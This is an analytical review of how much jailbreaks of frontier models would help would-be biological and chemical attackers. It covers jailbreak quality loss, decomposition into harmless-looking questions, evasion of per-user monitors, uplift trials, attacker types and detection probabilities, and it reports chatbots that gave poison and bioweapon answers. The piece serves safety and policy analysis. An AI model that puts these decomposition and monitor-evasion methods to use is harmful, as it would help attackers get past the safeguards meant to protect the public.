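The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. In one case, a model that normally solved 94% of primary-school maths problems would have solved only about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the one model tested with its real safeguards, the largest tax was 26%. Jailbreaks that got past refusals equally often could have very different taxes, so success rate alone is a poor measure of how much a jailbreak helps.

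Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks degraded larger models' answers about as much as smaller models'. A year later, Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lost less. The 7.7% average loss mentioned earlier was for their strongest model, Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort, while the weakest, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1%. Developers therefore may not be able to count on jailbreaks to keep degrading answers as models improve.

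The newer result is probably the better guide to today's models. Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, but the two larger ones were almost equally good to begin with, scoring 79% and 83% on biology and 94% and 95% on maths, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a benefit from greater capability. Zhu and colleagues covered a much wider range of ability and took most of their jailbreaks from experienced red-teamers. But all their models came from Anthropic, their questions were harmless, and most of the jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

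The loss also varied by task. On four of the five benchmarks, jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored within about five percentage points of its normal accuracy. On the fifth, which involves multi-step laboratory scenarios, its accuracy fell from 97% to 73%. Across all models, the relative loss was nearly twice as large on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning as on the one that needed the least.

A preliminary test suggests that the loss may be larger still when the model works through a long task with tools. Nine jailbreaks lowered the score of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 from 58.6% to about 35% on average, with individual losses ranging from 2% to 76% of the original score. Most were adapted from jailbreaks meant for single questions, and Zhu and colleagues expect that a skilled attacker might find adaptations that reduce performance less. OpenAI reports that AISI's jailbreaks left GPT-5.6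 about as capable as before on hacking benchmarks, which also suggests that large losses on long tasks aren't inevitable.

A jailbreak that makes a model's answers worse can still help an attacker if those answers are better than the ones they could get otherwise. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks. If a strong model gets 90% of questions right and a jailbreak reduces that by a fifth, the attacker still gets 72% accuracy, which is a large improvement if the best model they can use freely gets 50%. The 2025 planning trial may therefore be a poor guide to how much a jailbreak of a 2026 model would help an attacker.

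### Harmless-looking fragments

Decomposition can help an attacker even if each answer is accurate and harmless on its own. According to press reports cited by Brown and colleagues, a man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and fireworks law. A search engine could probably have answered much of this, so the case is better evidence that attackers ask such questions than that the answers help them much.

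Two papers from 2024 set out the general argument. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring what an attacker learns from all the permitted answers together, instead of checking whether any single answer is forbidden. Suppose the attacker's confidence in the correct answer is *p* before talking to the model and *q* afterwards. The leak is then:

*q* × log(*q*/*p*)

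Using natural logarithms, a rise in the attacker's confidence from 25% to 75% gives a leak of about 0.82. A rise from 1% to 3% also triples that confidence but gives only 0.03, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. On biology questions, harmless-looking requests leaked about twice as much as a conventional jailbreak. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any safeguard that guarantees a limit on leakage must make the model less useful to legitimate users, since they often need the same facts.

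Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, extended the argument to several models. A well-protected model can do the difficult but harmless parts of a task, while a weaker, unprotected model does the easy but malicious parts. They found that combinations produced outputs such as hacking scripts and manipulative tweets much more often than either model alone, and concluded that testing models one at a time is inadequate.

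Later studies, such as the decomposition tests by Brown and colleagues, have used harder questions and stronger models. When Brown and colleagues split up questions that the strong model was willing to answer directly, the final answers got worse. Even so, an answer assembled from fragments can be much better than a refusal.

The attacker has to divide up the task and combine the results. In these tests, a weak model did both, so the attacker wouldn't have needed much expertise. But a real weapon project is harder to divide than a multiple-choice question, and knowing which questions to ask may be the expertise that a novice lacks. This obstacle will probably shrink as freely available models get better at planning.

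Harmless answers can also make another model better at harmful tasks. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained an open model on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless chemistry questions, which closed about 39% of the gap between the open model and a jailbroken Claude on the chemical weapons tasks. Training on answers from less closely related fields helped much less, and training on harmful answers helped more, so blocking harmful answers still had some value. The tasks were written, so the 39% measures improvement in the instructions, not in anyone's ability to carry them out. But a filter for harmful answers can't prevent this kind of training, and the developer can't monitor or ban people who run the resulting model on their own computers.

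The most obvious defence is to look at all of a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues' monitor, which does this, ranked a harmful user as more suspicious than a harmless one about 86% of the time, up from 71% when the same model judged requests separately. Attackers who adapted to the monitor could still cause many more false alarms. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that such monitoring fails when the developer can't tell which requests belong to the same attacker.

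### One decisive fact

Most of these weaknesses matter less to an attacker who needs only one fact. A jailbreak that scores badly on average might still reveal that fact, and neither a rubric score nor a jailbreak tax would show this.

Like the scientist stuck on one hard step, this attacker has to supply everything else. Someone with that much training may also be able to check the answer against what they already know or with a small experiment.

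Random errors are only a modest obstacle for someone with one question, because they can ask it again. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, the majority of five answers will be right about 84% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. It also gives monitors more chances to detect the misuse, though five queries are far fewer than a novice would need for a whole project.

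### When errors protect

Errors are a much bigger obstacle when an attacker needs many details to be right at once. Suppose a procedure depends on 20 details, and a helpful-only model gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 are right is about 36%. If a jailbreak reduces the model's accuracy by 7.7%, to about 88% per detail, the chance that all 20 are right falls to about 7%.

How much a jailbreak's errors hinder an attacker depends on how easily the attacker can check each detail. If mistakes are immediately obvious, as when a program fails to run, the attacker can ask again. Getting all 20 details right would then take about 23 answers on average, compared with 21 from the helpful-only model, so the errors would hardly matter.

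Now suppose the only way to find a mistake is to carry out the whole three-week procedure, and a failure gives no clue about which detail was wrong. If the attacker starts again with fresh answers each time, they would need almost ten months on average to succeed, compared with about two months using the helpful-only model. Real failures usually provide some clues, so the true delay would be shorter, but a small loss of accuracy can still become a serious obstacle when checking is slow and expensive.

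In Anthropic's public challenge, participants who passed question 6 needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader. A novice without that feedback would probably get less out of the same jailbreak than the participants did. An expert could check some of the answers themselves.

Continued access to the model also weakens the protection that errors in its answers provide. An attacker who can describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong may be able to correct earlier mistakes, even if some of the new advice is wrong too. Errors are therefore most useful as a defence when the jailbreak is short-lived, or when monitors catch the attacker before he or she can ask many follow-up questions.

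A developer could in principle add errors on purpose, since some models already give false answers instead of refusing. The errors might mislead a novice for weeks, but they would also mislead a legitimate researcher whose question the model had misjudged as dangerous. They would also make red-team results harder to interpret, because graders often accept such answers as real.

Errors, deliberate or not, offer little protection against an expert who needs one answer and can check it. A developer should probably assume that a jailbreak doesn't reduce the quality of the answers this attacker gets.

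## Helpful-only models as a measure of a complete jailbreak

A developer can't test every jailbreak that attackers might find, but it can test the helpful-only model, which has no safeguards. A jailbreak only gets around safeguards, so even a perfect one should give an attacker no more help than the helpful-only model would. If novices with the helpful-only model do no better than novices with a search engine, no jailbreak of that model should help a novice more than a search engine would, regardless of how many jailbreaks exist or how long they last.

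The bakery could run this test by lending its unrestricted chatbot to a few amateur bakers. If their cakes still sink in the middle, the rival probably won't win the competition by jailbreaking the public version.

The reasoning holds only if the helpful-only model is at least as capable as the public one, the testers get as much out of it as an attacker would, and the test resembles a real attack. It also assumes that attackers won't improve the model with their own tools or training. All of these assumptions are somewhat doubtful.

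### Getting the most out of the model

The helpful-only version isn't always the most capable. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the public version beat the helpful-only version on one of two long virology tasks. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 came from an earlier stage of training and occasionally refused harmful biology tasks or did them badly, though Anthropic thought this too rare to affect its conclusions. In automated tests, a developer can run both versions and keep the higher score, but human trials are usually too slow and expensive to repeat for every version.

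People are probably a bigger source of error than the choice of version. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models often did better alone than with a novice using them. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, leading experts scored 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Newer models may account for some of the gap between the last two groups, but an attacker who copied the model's answers might have beaten most of the novices.

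The models in Zhang's study also had safeguards, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially harmful uses. The 4.16 figure is therefore closer to what ordinary users could already get than to the most a jailbreak could provide.

### A trial of written plans

Anthropic's trial for Opus 4 resembled its virus-planning trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus a helpful-only Claude model. Deloitte graded the plans.

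The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reports these results as an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. It considered Opus 4's 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out danger.

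That caution was reasonable, because the groups were small. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points on both the 25% and the 63%. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% range for Opus 4's uplift is 1.8 to 3.6, so the trial can't show whether the uplift is above or below 2.8.

*Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out that even perfect plans couldn't have reached the upper limit, because five times 25% is 125%. The ratio also depends heavily on how well the internet control group does. If that group had scored 10%, the same 63% would have counted as an uplift of 6.3.

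Every participant's plan also had critical failures, so if Deloitte had graded the plans only as workable or unworkable, both groups might have scored zero. Opus 4 clearly helped people write better plans, but the trial doesn't show that it helped anyone write a workable one.

### A trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices do the physical work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. About half of the participants had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic,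 Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, although its results suggest that a jailbreak would add nothing in this case. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

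They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a later analysis and estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models somewhat lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. Participants with models did tend to get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

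There is little sign that small gains compounded in this trial. A gain of 1.42 on each of three tasks would multiply to about 2.9 over the whole sequence, but the estimated gain for completing all three central tasks in the same analysis was only 1.32.

The test was at least close to a complete jailbreak. The models ran without safety classifiers, though they may still have had refusal training. Refusals probably weren't a major obstacle, since research laboratories do this kind of work routinely.

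Poor use of the models was a more serious limitation. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, yet 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants also couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions, as a real attacker could. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

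### Whether newer models would do better

One explanation for the weak result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing experiments rather than reading about them. If this were the whole explanation, better models might not help novices much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found another cause. The models frequently gave wrong advice, including about which materials to use. Newer models gave more accurate advice, so this part of the barrier to novices has probably weakened since 2025.

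*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that laboratory inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Hong and colleagues' results partly support this. They had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, but 55% of the internet group managed it. But the other central tasks were much harder, and about 94% of all participants failed to complete the full sequence.

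Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks, but it measures how well models interpret experimental data, not whether they help novices do experiments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and run the equipment. Such laboratories could eventually reduce the skill a user needs, but experts built this one and didn't measure how much a novice could do with it.

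Hong and colleagues' trial is therefore the best evidence about laboratory work, but it can't set an upper limit on what a jailbreak of a current model would add.

### Why written and laboratory trials differ

Part of the difference between the two trials comes from the scoring. Deloitte gave partial credit for incomplete plans, while Hong and colleagues' main outcome required people to finish three tasks. When Hong's team counted steps instead, the models looked more helpful.

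The trials also covered different parts of an attack. Anthropic's participants had to plan how to acquire a weapon but did no laboratory work. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, so nobody had to set one up or obtain materials without attracting attention.

A model can increase the overall danger even if it is useless in the laboratory. Suppose it raises the rival's chance of writing a workable recipe from 10% to 25%, while his chance of baking it properly stays at 6%. His overall chance rises from 0.6% to 1.5%, which is still low but two and a half times as high as before.

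The planning trial therefore suggests that robustness matters most against people who could carry out a good plan if they had one. The laboratory trial suggests that in mid-2025, a jailbreak would have been much less help to someone who couldn't carry out such a plan. Averaging the two results would be a mistake because they describe different obstacles, and an attacker has to overcome both.

### Models trained for misuse

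A helpful-only model has not been trained to be especially good at harmful tasks, but an attacker with the model's weights could train it to be.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately trained it to solve hacking challenges. The resulting models are a stricter baseline than a helpful-only model because they include abilities that an attacker could add.

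The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below its High level for both biology and cyber. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase open models' biological capabilities but wouldn't substantially advance them.

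This is fairly good evidence about the near-term risk from gpt-oss, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. It is weaker evidence about the long term, because people can keep modifying a downloaded model for years as those methods improve. Wallace and colleagues also didn't test people using the models, so their results don't show how much a novice would gain.

The right baseline depends on the attacker's access to the model. Someone who jailbreaks a model on its developer's servers generally can't retrain it, so a helpful-only model with good tools is a reasonable upper limit. The baseline should include tools because an attacker can connect a jailbroken model to their own software. If the model is open or stolen, the developer should assume that attackers will also train it further. Attackers can also combine the two kinds of access, since Kaunismaa and colleagues showed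 that people can improve an open model by training it on a protected model's answers.

### What Mythos 5 can do without safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This claim is about capable teams rather than novices, and most of the evidence for it comes from exercises on paper.

Anthropic considered one harmless exercise its strongest single piece of evidence. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a fictional plant disease. Three of the teams included a specialist in plant diseases. Two of the other three teams beat every specialist team. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

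Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but six teams are too few to be confident, and no team worked without the model, so nobody knows how large the advantage would have been. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a similar exercise in which the specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

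Other exercises dealt with weapons directly. In a chemical trial, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but three people are a very small comparison group. In a biological trial, five teams of three each planned a catastrophic attack. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

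Experts who questioned the model at length were also impressed, and two biologists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better. But it made arithmetic errors, presented invented figures as confidently as real ones, and sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with the plan anyway. The model was more useful to people with more expertise, partly because they could catch these mistakes.

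That helps explain why Anthropic was more worried about well-resourced teams. It also limits what developers can conclude from trials with novices. A model that gives novices no uplift because they can't spot its errors may still give experts a lot, so a developer needs a separate upper limit for each kind of attacker.

The expert ratings for Mythos 5.1 show how uncertain this evidence is. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biologists gave it a median score of 2, which indicates that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it zero. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, although Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 slightly more capable. The use of the helpful-only version may partly explain these ratings, since Anthropic says that some of the flaws testers found may be more pronounced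 in that version.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, criticises Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts and for not disclosing any independent check of its biological and chemical findings. The reviewers still agree that the model probably can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that a Mythos-class model without safeguards would speed up a capable team, but doesn't establish by how much.

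### How much safeguards have to protect

Suppose attackers score *B* without a model, *H* with its helpful-only version, and *J* with a jailbreak. The most that safeguards can protect is *H* − *B*, and the share of it that the jailbreak gives away is:

(*J* − *B*) / (*H* − *B*)

In the Opus 4 planning trial, *B* was 25 and *H* was 63, so the most the safeguards could prevent was a 38-point gain. A jailbreak that raised novices' scores to 44 would give them half of that gain. If *H* equaled *B*, there would be no gain to prevent, and making the model harder to jailbreak would prevent no catastrophe in that domain.

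The size of the gap depends on what else attackers can use. If they could freely use a model as good as Sonnet 4, which brought novices to 42%, Opus 4's safeguards would prevent only a further 21-point gain. The smaller gap wouldn't make the world safer, because attackers would already have gained the other 17 points from the other model, and stronger safeguards on Opus 4 couldn't prevent that.

A small gap can also grow quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run a political or commercial influence campaign by itself, so jailbreaking it for that purpose would have achieved little. By September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model was trying to influence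 simulated people and the test had become too easy to be informative. Still, a developer that had neglected its safeguards because of the July result would have had to reconsider within two months.

Few developers have measured the gap with human participants. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of seven leading developers, found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

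When a trial finds no significant uplift, a developer should look at the largest effect consistent with the data. For the three central tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, the upper end of the 95% interval was a 2.35-fold increase in success. Applied to the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, that would mean about 15% of novices would succeed, or nine more per 100 people who tried. This increase would hardly matter if one person a decade made a serious attempt, but it would matter a great deal if hundreds did.

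## How many attackers there are, and how skilled

Few people seem to seriously attempt mass murder with biological or chemical weapons, and most who do lack at least one skill they need. A jailbreak helps most when the model can supply the missing skill.

### Three skills that need not go together

An attacker who relies on a protected model needs some expertise in the weapon, the skill to jailbreak the model, and the ability to organise a project and keep going after failures. One person rarely has all three. For example, a skilled jailbreaker may lose interest before finishing a long project, and someone patient enough to finish it may know too little about the weapon.

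Suppose one in 100 would-be attackers has the necessary expertise, one in 100 can jailbreak a model, and one in 100 is persistent enough. If these traits are independent, one in a million has all three. If a model supplies the expertise and somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, an attacker needs only persistence, which one in 100 has. The real difference between the two cases is probably smaller because capable people tend to have several of these traits.

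Persistence is also uncommon. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, drew on past terrorist plots and a survey to judge how long people would keep working on a biological weapon. He estimates that of those who put in a month, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 30%.

Making jailbreaks time-consuming to find is therefore a better defence than it might seem. Someone who works ten hours a week and gives up after a month would not find a jailbreak that takes 50 hours. Those 50 hours would still barely delay someone prepared to work for a year.

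### Which attackers the barrier stops

The table sorts attackers into four rough types. The last column applies to a model whose jailbreaks are hard to find and not public.

| Attacker | Expertise in the weapon | Skill at jailbreaking | Ability to organise and persist | Does the barrier stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Little or none | Mostly copies published techniques | Usually low | Often |
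| Small group | Perhaps one trained member | Depends on who joins | Moderate | Sometimes |
| Funded organisation | Can recruit specialists | Can hire or buy it | High | Rarely |
| State | Has its own scientists | Can hire it, or avoid needing it | Very high | Almost never |

Jailbreak robustness works best against lone novices, who need the most help from a model and are least able to jailbreak it. Its effect on a small group is harder to predict, because one member who jailbreaks models as a hobby can provide jailbreaks for everyone else.

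A funded organisation can pay someone to find a jailbreak. The $26,000 that Anthropic offered for a universal jailbreak would be a trivial expense for a group with millions of dollars. Such a group may worry more about monitoring, since one report to the police could expose the whole project.

States have built biological weapons without help from AI. Righetti cites estimates that South Africa spent about $30 million on its programme, Iraq $80 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion. A state could also steal a model or train its own, so jailbreak robustness has little effect on whether it can get AI help.

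A lone expert doesn't fit neatly into the table. The FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. Someone with his expertise could get past a barrier that only makes long conversations difficult, as could the scientist stuck on one hard step.

### The historical record

States, rather than terrorist groups, have caused nearly all the deaths from biological weapons. Frischknecht's *The History of Biological Warfare* reports that disease agents and toxins killed several tens of thousands of people in twentieth-century warfare, mainly during Japanese attacks on China in the Second World War.

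*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 2001) is the standard survey of attacks by individuals and groups. Righetti counts 14 cases in the survey where terrorists were interested in a biological weapon, and in eight of them they acquired one. A newer database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots lists 581 attempts to obtain a weapon, of which 263 succeeded. Individuals seeking biological agents had a much lower success rate, at 10 out of 48.

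Obtaining an agent is much easier than killing thousands of people with it, so even 10 out of 48 is less alarming than it may sound. The success rates are also probably too high, as Righetti points out, because researchers are more likely to hear about attempts that succeed.

Past predictions are a reason for caution too. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists once expected terrorists to cause a mass-casualty event with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. It didn't happen. But if terrorists have failed mainly because the work is hard, their record is weak evidence of what they could do with a tool that makes it easier.

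### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese sect, is the best-documented example of a group that had money and persistence but too little expertise. Its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

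The sect was worth between $500 million and $2 billion in today's money, and Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million of this on weapons of mass destruction. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) describes its attempts to develop nuclear and chemical weapons.

Aum Shinrikyo also ran what Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered, but the programme failed. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, used insiders' accounts to examine the difficulties in detail. Members tried to produce and spray biological agents, but poor laboratory conditions probably ruined at least some of their work. They kept trying despite repeated failures, though they eventually turned to sarin.

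Danzig thinks chemical weapons suited the sect better because a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", he said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

A jailbreak barrier would probably do little to stop a group like Aum Shinrikyo today, since a group that tolerated years of failure is unlikely to give up after a few weeks of refusals. It is less clear how much such a group would gain from the model. Hong and colleagues' trial found little benefit for novices in the laboratory, but Anthropic expects a larger benefit for well-resourced teams using Mythos 5 without safeguards.

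Few groups resemble Aum. Bleek counts its programme and the 2001 anthrax letters as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. Simpler attacks can also be cheaper and deadlier. Righetti cites an estimate that al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 in today's money on the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people.

### Questions to ChatGPT

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, starting in the summer of 2025 (summarised in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). ChatGPT gave some of them instructions that a high school student could follow, and experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities, although it says it notifies them when a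 threat is credible.

This is good evidence that people ask such questions and that safeguards sometimes fail, but much weaker evidence about how many people are trying to kill on a large scale. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, which are better suited to murdering one person than thousands. Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* relays the Journal's caveat that the users may have been testing the chatbot's limits. It also describes a user who asked about a poison and then mentioned killing his parents. That was a serious threat if he meant it, but not catastrophic misuse.

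Asking a question also takes almost no effort, while an attempt usually takes months and means buying equipment, finding somewhere to work and risking prison. Among 300 users, there would be three attempts if one in 100 were serious, and 30 if one in ten were. The Journal's account doesn't show which share is closer to the truth.

The count could also be too low. It covers only people OpenAI noticed, and a careful attacker would hide their purpose or split the task into harmless-looking questions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that people sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

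### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

The evidence of intent is stronger for Boko Haram, the Nigerian insurgent group. In 57 interviews, 27 former members told Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, that the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and design bombs (Premium Times, *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*).

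The three skills apparently came from different people. Former commanders said that foreign Islamic State operatives introduced the group to AI starting around 2023, supplied laptops and paid accounts, and taught members to get past safeguards. The group had its own engineers and bomb-makers. NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI* reports that one former commander described a 23-member AI unit that trained senior commanders. If these accounts are accurate, a weapons expert in such a group doesn't need to know how to jailbreak a model.

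Juelich couldn't independently confirm several of the claims, and the study includes no records from the AI companies. She also cautions that the study can't establish whether AI made the group more effective. In one reported case, fighters asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack, though Pearl points out that a good book on motorcycle riding would probably have helped too.

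All of these reported uses involve conventional fighting. Boko Haram's insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people, so the group hardly needs a biological weapon to kill many people. A contagious weapon could also kill its own supporters, and Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person.

### How many serious attempts to expect

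Righetti roughly estimates how many people worldwide could afford the equipment to make a weapon that could start an epidemic, and how many of them would spend at least a month working on one in a given year. His estimates cover individuals and groups of up to five.

| Background | People who could afford it | Would try each year, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 0.3 |
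| Science or engineering degree | 20 million | 0.03 |
| Other | 200 million | 0.01 |

Multiplying the columns gives between two and three attempts a year, about three quarters of them by people with neither kind of degree. Biologists are the most likely to try, but there are so few of them that they would make only about one attempt every 20 years.

Righetti's rates are mostly guesswork, based on comparisons with events such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, and his ranges are so wide that the total could be below one attempt a year or above 60. Official records may not help much. The US has had only about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told him they believed that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

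### What 200 attempts add up to

In the Redwood Research example, an attacker who needs 100 queries has about a 0.6% chance of escaping detection. That looks reassuring for one attacker. For *N* independent attackers, the chance that at least one escapes is:

1 − (1 − 0.006)^*N*

| Number of attempts | At least one escapes, if each has a 0.6% chance | If each has a 0.06% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
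| 20 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 70% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 45% |

The monitors would probably miss at least one of 200 attempts. To keep the chance of missing any below 5%, they would have to miss fewer than one in about 3,900. But at two or three attempts a year, 200 attempts would take around 75 years.

Attackers who escape detection may still fail to build or use the weapon. If one in 20 of those who escape succeeded, 200 attempts would give about a 6% chance of at least one successful attack.

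### Tightening access after the first attempts

Redwood Research itself raises the problem of 200 attackers. It proposes that if more than three FBI investigations into attempted bioweapon construction with a developer's models are open at once, the developer should either shut down access to the biology model or make its monitoring substantially more reliable.

This would help a lot if attempts came one at a time. Suppose every attempt ends in either an escape or an investigation that stays open. The chance that somebody escapes before the fourth investigation is about 2.4%, compared with 70% for all 200 attempts. Some risk would remain under the tighter rules, but the developer would no longer rely on the same defences against all 200 attackers.

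The reply is weaker if attempts overlap. If a newly published jailbreak led 50 people to try at once, there would be a 26% chance that at least one escaped, and the developer might have no time to react. The reply also assumes that failed attempts come before a successful one. A developer can learn from one fraudulent payment and prevent the next, but if the first success causes an epidemic, tightening access afterwards does nothing for its victims.

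Investigations also reveal only the attackers whom monitors catch, so the count leaves out anyone skilled enough to defeat the monitors with a jailbreak. And if a developer bans suspicious users without telling the police, as OpenAI reportedly did, those cases never become investigations. Redwood's rule therefore needs a clear standard for what developers should report, or the count could stay at zero because developers didn't report cases.

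### People who wouldn't otherwise have tried

The number of attackers may depend on how good the models are. Righetti reasons that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. He assumes that a model able to coach novices through both the laboratory work and the planning would double the share of non-experts who try. This is a judgement, because nobody has measured the effect.

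Uplift trials can't measure how a model changes the number of attackers, because they recruit people and ask all of them to attempt the task. If a model doubles each attacker's chance of success and triples the number of attackers, successful attacks become six times as likely (as long as they remain rare), but a trial would detect only the doubling.

Publicity could have a similar effect. Righetti cites research suggesting that news coverage of suicides and mass shootings encourages imitation. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people inspired by a group they had no contact with carried out about half of them. But the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

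People drawn in by publicity would probably be less skilled than those who would have tried anyway, so safeguards should stop a larger share of them. Suppose publicity increases the number of attempts from 20 to 200, but each newcomer is only a tenth as likely as the others to escape detection. The expected number of escapes would then nearly double, rather than increase tenfold.

### What experts forecast

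In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
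| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

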